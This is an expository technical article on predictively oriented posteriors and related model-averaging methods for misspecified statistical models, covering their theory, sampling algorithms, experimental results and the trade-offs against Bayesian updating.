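A forecast is calibrated if events happen as often as it predicts. With log loss and convex recovery, McLatchie and colleagues prove that prediction sets become calibrated as n grows, even if the learner chooses the sets from the data. Suppose the predictive distribution gives a set C probability 0.95. The true probability of C differs from 0.95 by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions, and Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to

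√( KL(ν‖p_q̂)/2 )

For example, a divergence of 0.02 nats limits the error in coverage to at most 0.1. Under convex recovery, the expected divergence tends to zero, and so does the error in coverage.

When the model is N(θ,1) and the truth is N(0,4), the ordinary posterior's 95 per cent prediction interval eventually covers only about 67 per cent of new observations. The predictively oriented posterior's coverage tends to 95 per cent if the theorem's conditions hold. Without convex recovery, the divergence has a positive lower limit, and the argument no longer gives exact coverage.

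### Moving particles

Standard sampling programs need to evaluate the target density at any θ, up to a constant. They can't do this with the fixed-point equation, because the density at one θ depends on p_q, which depends on all of q. McLatchie and colleagues therefore represent q by m parameter values, or particles, that move together.

Their method builds on Langevin dynamics, in which a point drifts towards higher density while random noise pushes it about. In the long run, the time the point spends in each region matches the density. With several particles, write p̄(xᵢ) for the average probability they give to xᵢ. Particle j drifts in the direction

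∇ln r(θⱼ) + β Σᵢ ( p(xᵢ|θⱼ)/p̄(xᵢ) )·∇ln p(xᵢ|θⱼ)

For a Gibbs posterior, the ratio in brackets would be 1 for every observation. Here it weights each observation's contribution, as in the multi-sample gradient, so the particles spread out to cover different parts of the data. "Mean-field" means that each particle depends on the others only through their average.

The particles reproduce the exact posterior only in the limit of infinitely many particles, infinite running time and vanishing step size. McLatchie and colleagues used 16 to 256 particles in their main examples and report that the step size needs careful tuning. They consider simple versions of the method infeasible for high-dimensional problems.

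### An explicit density for m particles

A year later, McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues (2026), in *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors*, removed the need to simulate this motion. For any fixed m, the particles settle into a joint distribution with an explicit density:

q_m(θ₁, …, θ_m) ∝ r(θ₁)·…·r(θ_m) · Πᵢ [ (1/m) Σⱼ p(xᵢ|θⱼ) ]^(βm)

This requires each particle's average p̄ to include the particle itself. The 2025 algorithm excluded it, and with log loss the resulting drifts are generally not the gradient of any joint log density.

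Any Markov chain Monte Carlo method can sample from q_m, including gradient-free ones. An accept-or-reject step can remove the error due to a finite step size. The learner draws many groups of m particles and pools them to approximate the predictively oriented posterior.

The training loss of one group's averaged forecast is the multi-sample loss of Morningstar and colleagues. If the particles are independent draws from q, the average of this loss over the draws is exactly P̂_{m,n}(q), and the full objective is the multi-sample objective. The new method also allows the particles to be dependent. When half the data come from N(−5,1) and half from N(5,1), two independent draws from a distribution with half its mass on each mean have an expected loss of 14.27 nats, because they coincide half the time. A joint distribution that always places one particle at each mean lowers the loss to 2.11 nats.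 The PAC-Bayes argument for groups also covers such joint distributions, with the same moment term ψ_m.

Finite m has two effects of different sizes. The bound on the predictive risk increases by a term of order 1/m. The pooled distribution's KL divergence from the exact posterior q̂ is at most

βn·( P̂_{m,n}(q̂) − P̂ₙ(q̂) )

which is of order βn/m. With 1,000 tosses of the 70 per cent coin and 16 particles, this limit is about 0.04 nats at the recommended learning rate but about 7 nats at β = 1. So a moderate number of particles can forecast well without a guarantee that they describe q̂ accurately.

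With log loss, q̂ may not exist. McLatchie and colleagues give an example with a single observation at 0, the model N(0, e^(−2θ)) and a standard normal prior on θ. Moving a weight of e^(−R/2) to values of θ near R lowers the log loss by roughly R/2, while the KL penalty for the move tends to zero as R grows. The exact objective therefore decreases without bound. The density for m particles still exists for every m. Its objective averages over groups of m particles outside the logarithm, so putting a small probability ε on values of θ near R lowers the loss only in proportion to εR, while the penalty grows like εR².

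When β = 1/m, the exponent βm is 1, and q_m is the ordinary Bayesian posterior for a mixture of m equally weighted components. This connection leads to a theorem that drops the uniform-convergence assumption but requires an exponent between 0 and 1 and a condition on the moments of p(x|θ)/p_q(x) at the best q. The bound has one term of order 1/m and another of order m/n, which balance when m is about √n, or 100 particles for 10,000 observations. Under convex recovery, the forecast then approaches the truth at the rate 1/√n in Rényi divergence, a relative of the KL divergence. Without convex recovery, the theorem does not show that the forecast approaches the best mixture, because the bound multiplies that mixture's divergence by a constant that depends on the exponent.

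If βm is a whole number, a much faster sampler is also available. It randomly assigns βm copies of each observation to the particles, with probabilities proportional to p(xᵢ|θⱼ), then updates each particle separately using only the copies assigned to it. When McLatchie and colleagues modelled crime in 85 French regions with 256 particles, this sampler took about two minutes to draw 4,000 samples, while a general-purpose gradient-based sampler took about four hours.

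### Related methods and their penalties

Several other methods also put the average inside the logarithm. They differ in the data they use to measure fit and in what they penalise:

| Method | Measure of fit | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Nonparametric maximum likelihood | P̂ₙ on the training data | None |
| Predictively oriented posterior | P̂ₙ on the training data | KL divergence from the prior |
| Predictive variational inference | P̂ₙ, with q from a restricted family | KL divergence from the prior or from the Bayesian posterior |
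| Stacking | Log loss of the weighted forecast on held-out data | None |
| Divergence-based weights | Log loss of the weighted forecast on the training data | KL divergence from weights that favour models with little overfitting |

Lai and Yao proposed predictive variational inference in 2024. Restricting q to a convenient family makes the problem easier to solve, but a single normal distribution cannot represent the split between −5 and 5 at any sample size. McLatchie and colleagues also point out that a learner penalised towards the Bayesian posterior minimises a combination of the two empirical risks, because the penalty equals n·R̂ₙ(q) + KL(q‖r) up to a constant. If the two risks have equal weight, the model is N(θ,1), the true distribution is N(0,4) and q is normal, the best variance for q at large n is τ² = 0.56. This gives a predictive risk of 2.423 nats, compared with 2.919 for the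 Bayesian limit and 2.112 for the best mixture.

Stacking and divergence-based weighting average a finite list of separate models, which need not be Bayesian. Stacking fits each model several times, leaving out a different part of the data each time, then chooses the weights that give the combined forecast the lowest log loss on the parts left out. This prevents a model from gaining weight by memorising the data. But stacking does not regularise the weights, which can be unstable in small samples.

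Olav Vassend's divergence-based weights, introduced in *A Divergence-Based Method for Weighting and Averaging Model Predictions*, use the full training set both to fit the models and to choose the weights. To correct for this double use, the method estimates each model's optimism, the amount by which its total training loss understates its total loss on a new sample of the same size. The prior weight of model k is proportional to e^(−optimism of k), and the weights w minimise

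KL(w‖prior weights) − Σᵢ ln( Σₖ wₖ·pₖ(xᵢ) )

For well-specified models fitted by maximum likelihood, optimism is roughly the number of parameters, so a model with 3 parameters has about 1,100 times the prior weight of a model with 10. The fit term grows with n but the optimism does not, so the prior weights matter most when n is small.

Vassend derives this penalty by requiring the objective to rank single models in the same way as the standard model selection criterion, which is a model's training loss plus its optimism. With all the weight on model k, the objective equals this criterion up to a constant. Within a broad class of divergences, only the KL divergence with a coefficient of one always gives the same ranking. Moving the logarithm inside the sum over models would give exponential weights, such as those used in Bayesian model averaging. Like the Bayesian posterior over parameters,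 these weights tend to concentrate on one model as n grows, even if a combination would predict better.

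## How much do predictions improve in experiments?

The gains reported so far range from less than 0.01 to more than 40 nats per observation. A wide range is expected, because averaging can gain at most the difference between the best single parameter and the best mixture, and experimenters who choose the true distribution themselves can make that difference as large as they like. Many of the early experiments, from 2020 to 2022, used true distributions chosen by the experimenters.

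### Five observations from a two-peaked truth

Morningstar and colleagues drew five observations from their 30–70 mixture of two normal distributions and fitted the model N(θ,1). They minimised each risk in three ways: exactly, on the sample, and on the sample with a KL penalty towards a normal prior of standard deviation 9. The resulting forecasts had these divergences from the truth, in bits:

| | Inferential risk | Predictive risk |
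|---|---|---|
| Sample only | 12 | 0.5 |
| Sample with prior penalty | 9.6 | 0.38 |
| Exact risk | 10.0 | 0.0 |

The Bayesian posterior has a divergence of 9.6 bits, so it forecasts slightly better than the exact minimiser of the inferential risk. After five observations the posterior's variance is still about 0.2. This spread lowers the divergence by roughly 2 bits, about as much as the error in the sample mean raises it. More data would remove both effects and leave the divergence at 10.0 bits.

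The paper's appendix describes a different true distribution, with peaks at −2 and 2 and variance 1. The best single curve would then be only about 1.6 bits from the truth, and the advantage would be about a sixth as large. The reported numbers match the main text's version.

### Networks with the wrong noise

The same paper contains three regression tasks, each with 10,000 training points. A small neural network predicts the centre of a normal distribution whose width is fixed. In the first task the outcomes scatter around a wavy curve far more widely than the model allows. In the second the amount of scatter changes with the input. In the third each outcome lies near the curve or near its mirror image, with equal probability. Morningstar and colleagues trained the network with three objectives and measured the divergence of each forecast from the truth:

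| Task | Standard variational | Second-order | Multi-sample (m = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too much scatter | 46.2 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| Changing scatter | 20.33 | 1.16 | 0.03 |
| Two branches | 14.21 | 11.57 | 0.15 |

The first entry, 46.2, is close to the theoretical value. If the true scatter has a standard deviation of 10 and the model's is 1, a forecast with exactly the right centre has a divergence of 47.2 nats. Training with the standard objective had therefore fitted the curve almost perfectly, and nearly all of the divergence comes from the model's fixed width.

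Some of the improvement under the second-order objective may come from the program rather than the theorem, because the program, like Masegosa's code, replaces p_max(x) with a sampled maximum. With the true p_max(x), even the tighter correction stays below one nat per observation, so it can offset only a small increase in loss from a wide spread.

On the two-branch task, the standard forecast stays near zero, halfway between the branches, where few outcomes lie. The multi-sample forecast follows both branches, even though q is a single hump over the network's weights. This is possible because the network's output is a nonlinear function of those weights. To test whether a more flexible q would help the other methods, Morningstar and colleagues repeated the task with a two-hump q. The divergences were then 14.19, 9.09 and 0.63, so changing the objective mattered far more than changing the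 family of q.

As a control, they gave the network two normal components, which makes the model well-specified for the two-branch data. The divergence was 0.017 for the standard objective and 0.007 for the multi-sample one. A third figure, 0.07, is also labeled multi-sample but presumably belongs to the second-order method. They did not check whether these differences exceed training noise.

### Completing and classifying images

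The true distribution of real images is unknown, so the papers report loss on held-out data. Morningstar and colleagues trained networks with 50 hidden units per layer to predict the bottom half of an image from the top half, using handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). The model treats pixels as independent and gives each a narrow normal distribution of fixed width. Both assumptions are wrong for real images.

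Morningstar and colleagues trained five networks for each objective and each m from 1 to 32. The standard objective gave about the same test loss at every m. The second-order and multi-sample objectives improved quickly at first as m grew, but then the gains levelled off or partly reversed. The researchers suggest that either the growing moment term ψ_m or noisier gradients caused this. Noisy gradients could disturb the optimisation directly. The moment term can't, because it isn't part of the training objective, but a large one would permit a wider gap between training and test loss.

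The differences were smaller in classification. When the network's weights were random, all the objectives reached comparable accuracy, and the multi-sample objective did so with a smaller KL divergence from the prior. This agrees with the theory of misspecification. A flexible classifier can already output almost any set of class probabilities, so a mixture of classifiers can represent little more than a single one can.

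Masegosa ran similar tests in 2020 on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, using networks with 20 hidden units. The baseline was the single network with the highest posterior density. In most tasks, the second-order objective gave a lower test loss than the standard one, and its tighter version gave a lower loss still. The exception was classification on CIFAR-10, where no variational method beat the single network. Masegosa attributes this to a poor prior or an overly simple family for q. Either would limit any variational method, however it treats the Jensen gap.

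### Predictively oriented posteriors on simulated data

The newer experiments compare whole posteriors instead of variational approximations. In 2025 McLatchie and colleagues fitted their linear regression to 500 observations under three kinds of misspecification: heavy-tailed noise, a coefficient that is randomly 2 or −2, and both together. They fitted a Gibbs posterior and a predictively oriented posterior with a kernel score, then tested each on 1,000 new observations with log loss and two other scores. The predictively oriented posterior gave better forecasts overall.

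In the random-coefficient example, suppose the input and the noise both have variance one. The best single regression sets the coefficient to zero, and its loss is 2 nats per observation higher than if the true coefficient's sign were known each time. An even mixture of the two regressions has a loss at most ln 2 higher than if the sign were known, so it beats the best single regression by at least 2 − ln 2 ≈ 1.31 nats per observation.

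The improvement is smaller in their classification example. Points fall uniformly in a square. Labels are all 0 in the top-left quarter, all 1 in the bottom-right quarter, and coin flips in the other two. A logistic regression has only one straight boundary, which runs diagonally through the coin-flip quarters, so its predictions there are too confident. Averaging two steep regressions, one with a vertical boundary and one with a horizontal one, gives the right probability in every quarter. The best single regression has a risk of about 0.47 nats, while the mixture's risk can get arbitrarily close to the entropy of 0.35 nats. With 1,000 observations, McLatchie and colleagues found that the predictively oriented posterior came close to the true probabilities and the Bayesian posterior did not.

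In a later paper, McLatchie and colleagues used simulated epidemics to test a differential-equation model that divides a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people and assumes a constant infection rate. When the data followed the model, all the posteriors gave similar forecasts. When the simulation added random shocks, or lowered the infection rate from 0.25 to 0.2 partway through, the Bayesian and Gibbs forecasts stayed narrow around one compromise curve, while the predictively oriented forecast, computed with 16 particles, widened. For this comparison, the paper gives forecast bands around the observed cases but no held-out score.

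### Galaxies, crime and neutrons

The largest real data set in McLatchie and colleagues' 2025 paper contains about 78,000 galaxies and quasars. A regression predicts each object's redshift, a measure of how much the universe's expansion has stretched its light, from its brightness at several wavelengths. The model has 21 parameters and assumes normal noise of fixed width, but a few objects have far higher redshifts than the rest. In ten-fold cross-validation, the predictively oriented posterior had lower log loss than the Bayesian posterior, and its intervals covered new objects at closer to the stated rates. The Bayesian intervals were too narrow, especially at nominal levels above 90 per cent. A predictively oriented posterior also had lower held-out loss for house prices in 506 districts of Boston, where neighbouring prices depend on one another and so violate the theory's assumption of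 independence.

The French crime data of the 1830s cover only 85 regions. McLatchie and colleagues modelled the number of crimes in each region with a Poisson distribution, whose variance must equal its mean, and used social indicators and neighbouring regions as predictors. They left out one region at a time and found that the predictively oriented posterior scored significantly better than Bayes with as few as 16 particles. A likely reason is that real counts vary more than a Poisson distribution allows. Averaging over different rates adds variance, as averaging over different centres widens a bell curve.

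In the nuclear example, neutrons scatter off calcium at different angles. Physicists approximate the 41-body problem with a two-body model that has seven parameters. The Bayesian forecast's 68 per cent interval covers only about half the measurements, and the predictively oriented forecast describes their spread more accurately. But McLatchie and colleagues used these same measurements for fitting, so the comparison measures fit and not performance on new data.

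### One long record instead of many observations

*Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties* (White, Bandy and Portone, 2025) tests a predictive objective in a setting common in engineering, where there is a single long record of measurements and a slow simulator. Its first example fits a straight line to 40 points on the curve 2xᵖ + 1, with noise of standard deviation 0.4, and raises p from near 1 to 3 so that the line fits increasingly badly. As p increases, the predictive method's intervals widen, while the standard method's hardly change.

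White and colleagues score the whole record as one observation, with loss −ln E_q[p(y|θ)], where y contains all 40 points. For a line with known noise, p(y|θ) is the product of two factors. One depends on how far the points lie from the best-fitting line, and the other on how far θ is from that line's parameters. The first factor is the same for every θ, so it doesn't affect q. With this loss, curvature can therefore widen q only by moving the best-fitting line away from the prior. Here the best slope moves from 2 to about 7, while the prior for the slope has mean 3 and standard deviation 1. If each point were scored separately, as in P̂ₙ, the misfit itself could widen q.

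White and colleagues also found that the two methods disagreed when the line was nearly right. We can reproduce this with a correct model. For 40 measurements of one quantity with the same noise, and a normal prior with standard deviation 1 centred on their average, the Bayesian posterior has a standard deviation of 0.063. The best normal q under the predictive loss for the whole record has a standard deviation of 0.248, almost four times as large.

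White and colleagues' second example models a contaminant spreading through porous ground when the dispersion process is uncertain. They added a correction term to the equations and fitted it together with the other parameters. They report that the predictive objective gave better uncertainty estimates and less biased parameters than standard inference.

### Weighting separate models

*A Divergence-Based Method for Weighting and Averaging Model Predictions* provides the cleanest test of whether to average over models inside or outside the logarithm, because its divergence-based weights differ from exponential weights only in that choice.

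Vassend used twelve public data sets with yes-or-no outcomes and six models, including logistic regression, random forests and gradient boosting. Each result averages 100 to 1,000 random splits into training and test data. Some of the test log losses were:

| Data set | Observations | Divergence-based | Exponential | Stacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cervical cancer | 65 | 0.270 | 0.272 | 0.287 |
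| Fertility | 99 | 0.275 | 0.283 | 0.286 |
| Breast cancer | 682 | 0.097 | 0.102 | 0.104 |
| Wine quality | 1,599 | 0.418 | 0.418 | 0.415 |
| Income | 30,161 | 0.326 | 0.345 | 0.321 |
| Mean of all twelve | | 0.337 | 0.344 | 0.341 |

Moving the average inside the logarithm lowered the loss by a mean of 0.007 nats. The largest gain, 0.019 nats, came on the largest data set, where the exponential weights had the most data to concentrate them on one model. These gains are thousands of times smaller than the 46 nats in the regression with too much scatter. The six models are flexible and were not designed to fail, so a mixture has much less error to correct.

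The advantage over stacking appears mainly in small samples. In a simulation with 10 to 200 observations, Vassend combined ten linear regressions, each using one to five of 20 inputs chosen at random, and repeated this 1,000 times. At the smallest sample sizes, both divergence-based and exponential weights gave substantially lower squared error than stacking. At the largest, stacking did about as well as the divergence-based weights, and exponential weights did worse. The divergence-based weights also varied least from one repetition to the next.

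Divergence-based weights had the best score on nine of the twelve data sets. More elaborate forms of stacking won on the other three, which were diabetes, wine quality and income. Vassend suggests that they won because they can combine forecasts nonlinearly. That cannot be the whole explanation, because ordinary stacking, which also takes a weighted average, beat divergence-based weights on wine quality and income too. Another possible cause is that the training data are used twice. The proof that divergence-based weights approach the best mixture assumes that each model's fit to its own training points converges to its fit to new points, but a random forest can keep fitting its training points much more closely than new ones, however large the sample.

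### When rewarding disagreement helps

Since P equals R minus the Jensen gap, an ensemble can improve either because its members get better or because they disagree more. To test the second, Masegosa started all the members from the same parameters and trained them on the same batches. These ensembles clearly outperformed the variational methods, and Masegosa credits the variance term, since without it the members would stay identical. But that term has zero slope when all members coincide, so something else, perhaps rounding error, must first separate them. The comparison was also with a single network, whereas the usual alternative is to train several networks from different random starting points, which makes them disagree even without a reward for doing so.

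In 2023 Taiga Abe, Kelly Buchanan, Geoff Pleiss and John Cunningham studied nearly 600 ensembles of neural-network classifiers and found evidence against rewarding diversity when the networks are large. They found that sacrificing the members' individual performance for diversity can help ensembles of small networks but harms ensembles of large ones. Discouraging diversity in ensembles of large networks often did no harm.

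Raising R to widen the gap lowers P, the loss of the averaged forecast, only if the gap grows by more than R does. With data split evenly between N(−5,1) and N(5,1), replacing a single bell curve at 0 with an even split between −5 and 5 raises R by 12.5 nats and opens a gap of 24.3, so P falls by 11.8. The result is different for two large classifiers that both give the correct label of a training example a probability of 0.99. If one of them instead gives it 0.79, R rises by 0.113 nats but the gap grows by only 0.006, so P rises from 0.010 to 0.117. Disagreement can therefore greatly improve predictions when a single bell curve sits between two clusters, but it can barely improve them on training labels that a network already fits.

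## What is given up by aiming at the predictive risk?

Even where averaging improves a forecast by many nats, the q used to make that forecast can't be used for everything a Bayesian posterior can. Most obviously, it can't be interpreted in the same way.

### What the weights mean

If the model contains the true distribution, the Bayesian posterior weight of θ is the probability that θ is the true value, given the prior and the data. The weights of a q chosen for its predictions can't be interpreted this way. When half the data come from N(−5,1) and half from N(5,1), the q that predicts best splits its weight evenly between −5 and 5. Using this q doesn't require believing that all the data come from just one of these distributions, with each equally likely to be the one.

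But the usual reading also fails for the Bayesian posterior when the model is misspecified, because every θ is then false. Olav Vassend offers two other readings for this case in *New Semantics for Bayesian Inference* (2022). The weight of θ could be the degree of belief that θ is the value closest to the truth, or the probability of θ on the supposition, known to be false, that some member of the model is true. Vassend argues that the two are equivalent. A reply, *Vassend on Verisimilitude and Counterfactual Probabilities* (2022), accepts the basic idea but argues that the technical details need correction.

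When a model is misspecified, the posterior probability of a hypothesis need not be the probability that it is the closest to the truth. The learner who allows only the biases 0.2 and 0.8 and has seen 14 heads in 20 tosses gets posterior odds of 65,536 to 1 for 0.8. After the same tosses, someone who started with all biases equally likely would give odds of about 25 to 1 that the true bias is nearer to 0.8 than to 0.2. So under misspecification the posterior has less meaning to lose than the objection suggests.

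McLatchie and colleagues give the predictively oriented posterior a reading of its own: the weight of θ is the fraction of the data that θ describes best. This works well for the two separate clumps at −5 and 5, but only roughly elsewhere. For a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time, 0.2 describes the tails better than 0.8 does, and tails make up 30 per cent of the tosses. Yet the best q gives 0.2 a weight of only one sixth. An exact version follows from the optimality condition for the best q, which implies

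q(θ) = E_ν[ q_x(θ) ]

where q_x is q after a Bayesian update on x. We divide each observation among the parameter values by Bayes' rule, and the weight of θ is its average share. A tail gives 44.4 per cent to 0.2 and a head gives 4.8 per cent, which averages to one sixth.

These shares do not shrink as data accumulate, and McLatchie and colleagues count that as an advantage. They cite the expansion rate of the universe and the magnetism of the muon as cases where measurements contradict the standard theory, though the size of the muon discrepancy depends on how physicists calculate the prediction. In their view, more of the same unexplained data should not make anyone more certain of a parameter value, whereas a Bayesian posterior would keep narrowing.

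However, q stays spread out only if mixing improves prediction, so a narrow q is not evidence that the model is right. For example, when the model is N(θ,1) and the truth is N(0,0.25), the best q is a point mass at zero, even though the model is wrong.

A wide q is also hard to interpret. McLatchie and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to 5,988 putts by professional golfers, with distance as the only input. Their q for the effect of distance had two peaks, and they suggest there may be two groups of golfers. But each putt is a single success or failure, and q affects the fit only through the average success rate at each distance. Two groups of golfers, or one group whose success rate does not follow a logistic curve, could produce the same averages.

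Vassend suggests in *A Divergence-Based Method for Weighting and Averaging Model Predictions* that weights on separate models express how much we trust each model for prediction relative to the others, and are not estimates of some "true" weight. This has to mean trust in a model as part of a combination, because in the example with two clumps, the curve at 0 gets no weight even though it predicts better alone than either the curve at −5 or the curve at 5.

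### Updating on one more observation

A Bayesian learner can discard each observation after using it, because today's posterior serves as the prior for tomorrow's data. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker built a general theory of updating around this property in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions* (2013). As *Semi-Modular Inference* (2020) states it, a rule ψ that turns a loss ℓ and a prior r into a new distribution is coherent if

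ψ{ ℓ(θ;x₂), ψ{ ℓ(θ;x₁), r } } = ψ{ ℓ(θ;x₁) + ℓ(θ;x₂), r }

For any fixed β, the Gibbs posterior is the same whether it is updated on all the observations together or one at a time, since it multiplies the prior by one factor per observation. The predictively oriented posterior lacks this property. Suppose the two-coin learner starts from even weights, uses β = 1 and sees a head and then a tail. Fitting q to both tosses together gives the 0.8 coin a weight of 0.5. Fitting q to the head alone gives that coin a weight of 0.721, and using that q as the prior for the tail gives 0.453. If the tail comes first, the final weight is 0.547.

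The learner therefore has to keep the data and refit q whenever a new observation arrives. This takes storage and computing time, but the refitted q does not depend on the order of the data.

Bayesian updating is also dynamically consistent, meaning that a plan that is best before the data arrive is still best afterwards. *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (McAlinn and Takanashi, 2026) reviews the result that conditioning by Bayes' rule is the only update with this property. Before any toss, the two-coin learner assigns probability 0.34 to two heads and 0.16 to a head followed by a tail. After one head, its planned probability of another is therefore 0.34/0.50 = 0.68, as Bayes' rule also gives. The predictively oriented posterior gives 0.632. If the coin is one of the two, with even odds, departing from the plan raises the expected log loss on the second toss by about 0.005 nats.

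McAlinn and Takanashi distinguish a belief posterior, which follows from a joint probability model for parameters and data, from a decision posterior, which a learner chooses because it does well on some criterion. They prove that an update based on a loss for each θ is a belief posterior only if the loss is the negative log-likelihood, up to scale and a term that depends on the data alone. Otherwise the prior is just a default, with a penalty for moving away from it. The predictively oriented posterior is clearly a decision posterior in their sense, although their theorem does not cover it, because its fit term is not an average of losses for single parameter values.

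We can then no longer compare models by marginal likelihood. For Bayes, exponentiating minus n times the minimum of the objective gives the probability of the data. Doing the same with the predictive objective for one coin toss gives 0.572 for heads and 0.572 for tails, which add up to 1.14, so they can't be probabilities. McAlinn and Takanashi recommend comparing decision posteriors by the score of their forecasts on new data. Lotfi and colleagues would prefer such a score for trained models anyway.

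Dynamic consistency is less compelling when no hypothesis is true. The planned forecast of 0.68 comes from a joint distribution under which the bias is 0.2 or 0.8, so a learner who knows that the bias is neither has little reason to keep to that forecast. Vassend (2019), in *Justifying the Norms of Inductive Inference*, starts from this limitation and argues for two more general updating rules, each reasonable in different contexts.

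*Generalized Variational Inference* (2019) gives a different reply, that coherence is desirable only if one accepts certain assumptions about the prior and unlimited computing power. According to that paper, these assumptions amount to using a KL penalty and allowing every q. But the predictively oriented posterior does both and is still incoherent, because it averages inside the logarithm. Its defence has to be that it forecasts better. Even when no hypothesis is true, Bayesian updating keeps its sequential guarantee relative to the best single parameter.

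### Forecasting several observations at once

The predictive risk P scores one new observation at a time. Suppose instead that a forecaster must give a probability to k future observations together, and that a single θ governs all of them. The risk per observation is

P⁽ᵏ⁾(q) = −(1/k) · E_ν[ ln E_q[ p(x₁|θ) · … · p(x_k|θ) ] ]

where the outer average is over k independent observations. With k = 1 this is P(q). The multi-sample bound uses m parameter values for one observation, whereas here one parameter value serves k observations.

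With an even split between the two coins, when the true coin is fair, the risk per toss is 0.693 for one toss and 0.728 for two. The increase comes from Bayesian updating, which is built into a joint forecast with a shared θ because the probability of a sequence is a product of successive forecasts. The first toss has a risk of 0.693. Whichever way it lands, the update moves the weights to 0.8 and 0.2, and the forecast gives the second toss a probability of 0.68 of landing on the same side. The risk of that forecast against a fair coin is 0.763, and the average of the two risks is 0.728.

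The table adds the bell curves N(θ,1) with truth N(0,4) and q = N(0,3), the best q for a single observation:

| Observations k | Two coins, even split | Bell curves, q = N(0,3) | Bell curve at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.693 | 2.112 | 2.919 |
| 2 | 0.728 | 2.548 | 2.919 |
| 10 | 0.795 | 2.897 | 2.919 |
| 100 | 0.867 | 2.928 | 2.919 |
| Limit | 0.916 | 2.919 | 2.919 |

From k = 17 on, the single curve at zero gives a better joint forecast than the mixture.

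The advantage of mixing vanishes for a simple reason. An average over θ cannot exceed the maximum over θ, so for every q

P⁽ᵏ⁾(q) ≥ E_ν[ min_θ L̂ₖ(θ) ]

where L̂ₖ(θ) is the average loss of θ on the k observations. The right side is the expected training loss of the maximum-likelihood value. Under the usual regularity conditions it tends to L(θ*) as k grows, and the point mass at θ* has a risk of exactly L(θ*) for every k. No q can therefore keep a fixed advantage per observation. For the bell curves, the best normal q has variance 3/k and saves 0.807 nats in total, however many observations the forecast covers.

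A forecaster can avoid this by dropping the shared θ and treating the observations as independent draws from the predictive distribution, which matches the bounds' assumption of independent data. The joint forecast is then p_q(x₁) · … · p_q(x_k), and its risk per observation is P(q) for every k. For the fair coin, this risk stays at 0.693.

The independent forecast is appropriate if q describes variation from one observation to the next, but not if q describes ignorance about one fixed value. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with two forecasters who both give heads a probability of 2/3. One believes the coin has that bias, while the other believes the coin always lands on the same side, which is heads with probability 2/3. For ten tails in a row, the first gives a probability of about 0.00002 and the second gives 1/3. The two forecasters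 get identical scores on single tosses, so fitting q with such a score cannot distinguish between them.

Some decisions depend on the difference. In another of their examples, a service recommends two films to a viewer of unknown type. Two of the films each have a 62 per cent chance of pleasing the viewer, with about a 13 per cent chance that neither does. Two others have a 50 per cent chance each, but each suits a different one of the two possible types, so the viewer is almost certain to enjoy one. A service that scores each film separately picks the first pair, even though the second is more likely to include a film the viewer enjoys. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) proves that a forecast can minimise the log loss for single outcomes and still lead to decisions no better than random guesses.

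Wen and colleagues also connect joint forecasts to updating. If a learner keeps only a summary of past data and its forecasts stay within ε nats in total of the ideal Bayesian forecasts, the summary must retain all but at most ε nats of the data's information about the joint distribution of future outcomes. A learner who stores all the data to refit a predictively oriented posterior meets this requirement.

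Researchers have disagreed about how much joint scores matter in practice. Wen and colleagues quote a 2021 paper by Wang and co-authors, which concluded that scores for single outcomes almost entirely determine the joint scores. *The Neural Testbed* (2021) compared neural-network methods and found clear differences once it scored ten outcomes together.

The best defence of a q fitted to single outcomes is to restrict its use. *Safe Probability* (2016) develops this idea for what it calls pragmatic distributions, which may predict some quantities well and others terribly, but do no harm if they are used only for the quantities they predict well. It is safe to use q to forecast one outcome at a time, but not to choose a pair of films, because that requires knowing what the outcomes have in common.

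### Repairing the model instead

Critics can also object that a learner who knows the model is wrong should fix it. If a mixture predicts better than any single parameter value, the learner can use that mixture as the model, with M components and a weight for each, and fit it by ordinary Bayesian inference. If the enlarged model contains the true distribution, minimising the inferential risk also minimises the predictive risk, and the learner regains coherent updating and the marginal likelihood.

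McLatchie and colleagues reply that an explicit mixture of M components multiplies the number of parameters by M. Their redshift regression has 21 coefficients, so three components would have 63, plus two free weights. The learner also needs a prior for the weights and for M. Swapping the labels of two components doesn't change the forecast, so "the first component" has no fixed meaning. A predictively oriented posterior needs only a prior on the original θ, and each coefficient keeps its definition.

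The contrast is smaller than this suggests. Representing q by 16 particles requires storing 16 copies of the parameters, so the saving is only in what the learner must specify. An explicit mixture also gives a distribution over the original θ, with the component weights as its probabilities. For m particles at β = 1/m, the predictively oriented method is ordinary Bayesian inference for an equally weighted mixture.

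Using a richer likelihood is often simpler than either. For the bell curves with truth N(0,4), making the width a free parameter adds only one number to the model and lets the Bayesian forecast approach the lowest possible risk of 2.112 nats. When the truth is N(0,0.25), the same change lowers the risk from 1.044 to 0.726 nats, while no choice of q over the original curves can lower it.

Morningstar and colleagues also got a better forecast on their two-branch task by repairing the model than by changing the objective. They could repair it because they knew that their data had two branches. But a scientist with a slow simulator of groundwater or an epidemic may know only that its forecasts are too confident, and may be unable to change its equations. Changing the objective suits these cases better because it doesn't require knowing what is wrong with the model.

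### When the source changes, or the parameter is the point

All the guarantees for new data assume that the data come from the same source as the training data, and most assume independent draws. If the source changes, P is still at most R, but the training data no longer give a bound on either risk. A mixture fitted to the old source can then do better or worse than a single model. Suppose a learner has fitted the split of 5/6 and 1/6 to a coin with a 70 per cent chance of heads. If the chance moves to 90 per cent, the split has a predictive risk of 0.441 nats, which is worse than the 0.362 of 0.8 alone. If it moves to 50 per cent, the split has 0.780, which is better than the 0.916 of 0.8 alone.

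Dependence between observations is a milder problem. Some PAC-Bayes bounds on R allow for it, but the theorems for the predictively oriented posterior do not.

A predictive objective can work badly when the aim is to learn the parameter itself, as Laplace's study of births shows. The predictive probability of a boy is the average of θ over q, so the fit to single births depends only on the mean of q. Once the mean is about 0.5097, the KL penalty keeps q as close as possible to the uniform prior, so q is still nearly flat between 0 and 1 after almost half a million births. It gives a probability of 0.485 that girls are more likely than boys, whereas Laplace found 10⁻⁴².

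The forecast for the next birth is as good as Laplace's, and the model is correct. But infinitely many choices of q give that forecast, and only the prior distinguishes between them in the objective. Scoring births in pairs that share a θ would help, because a spread-out q overstates how often two births match.

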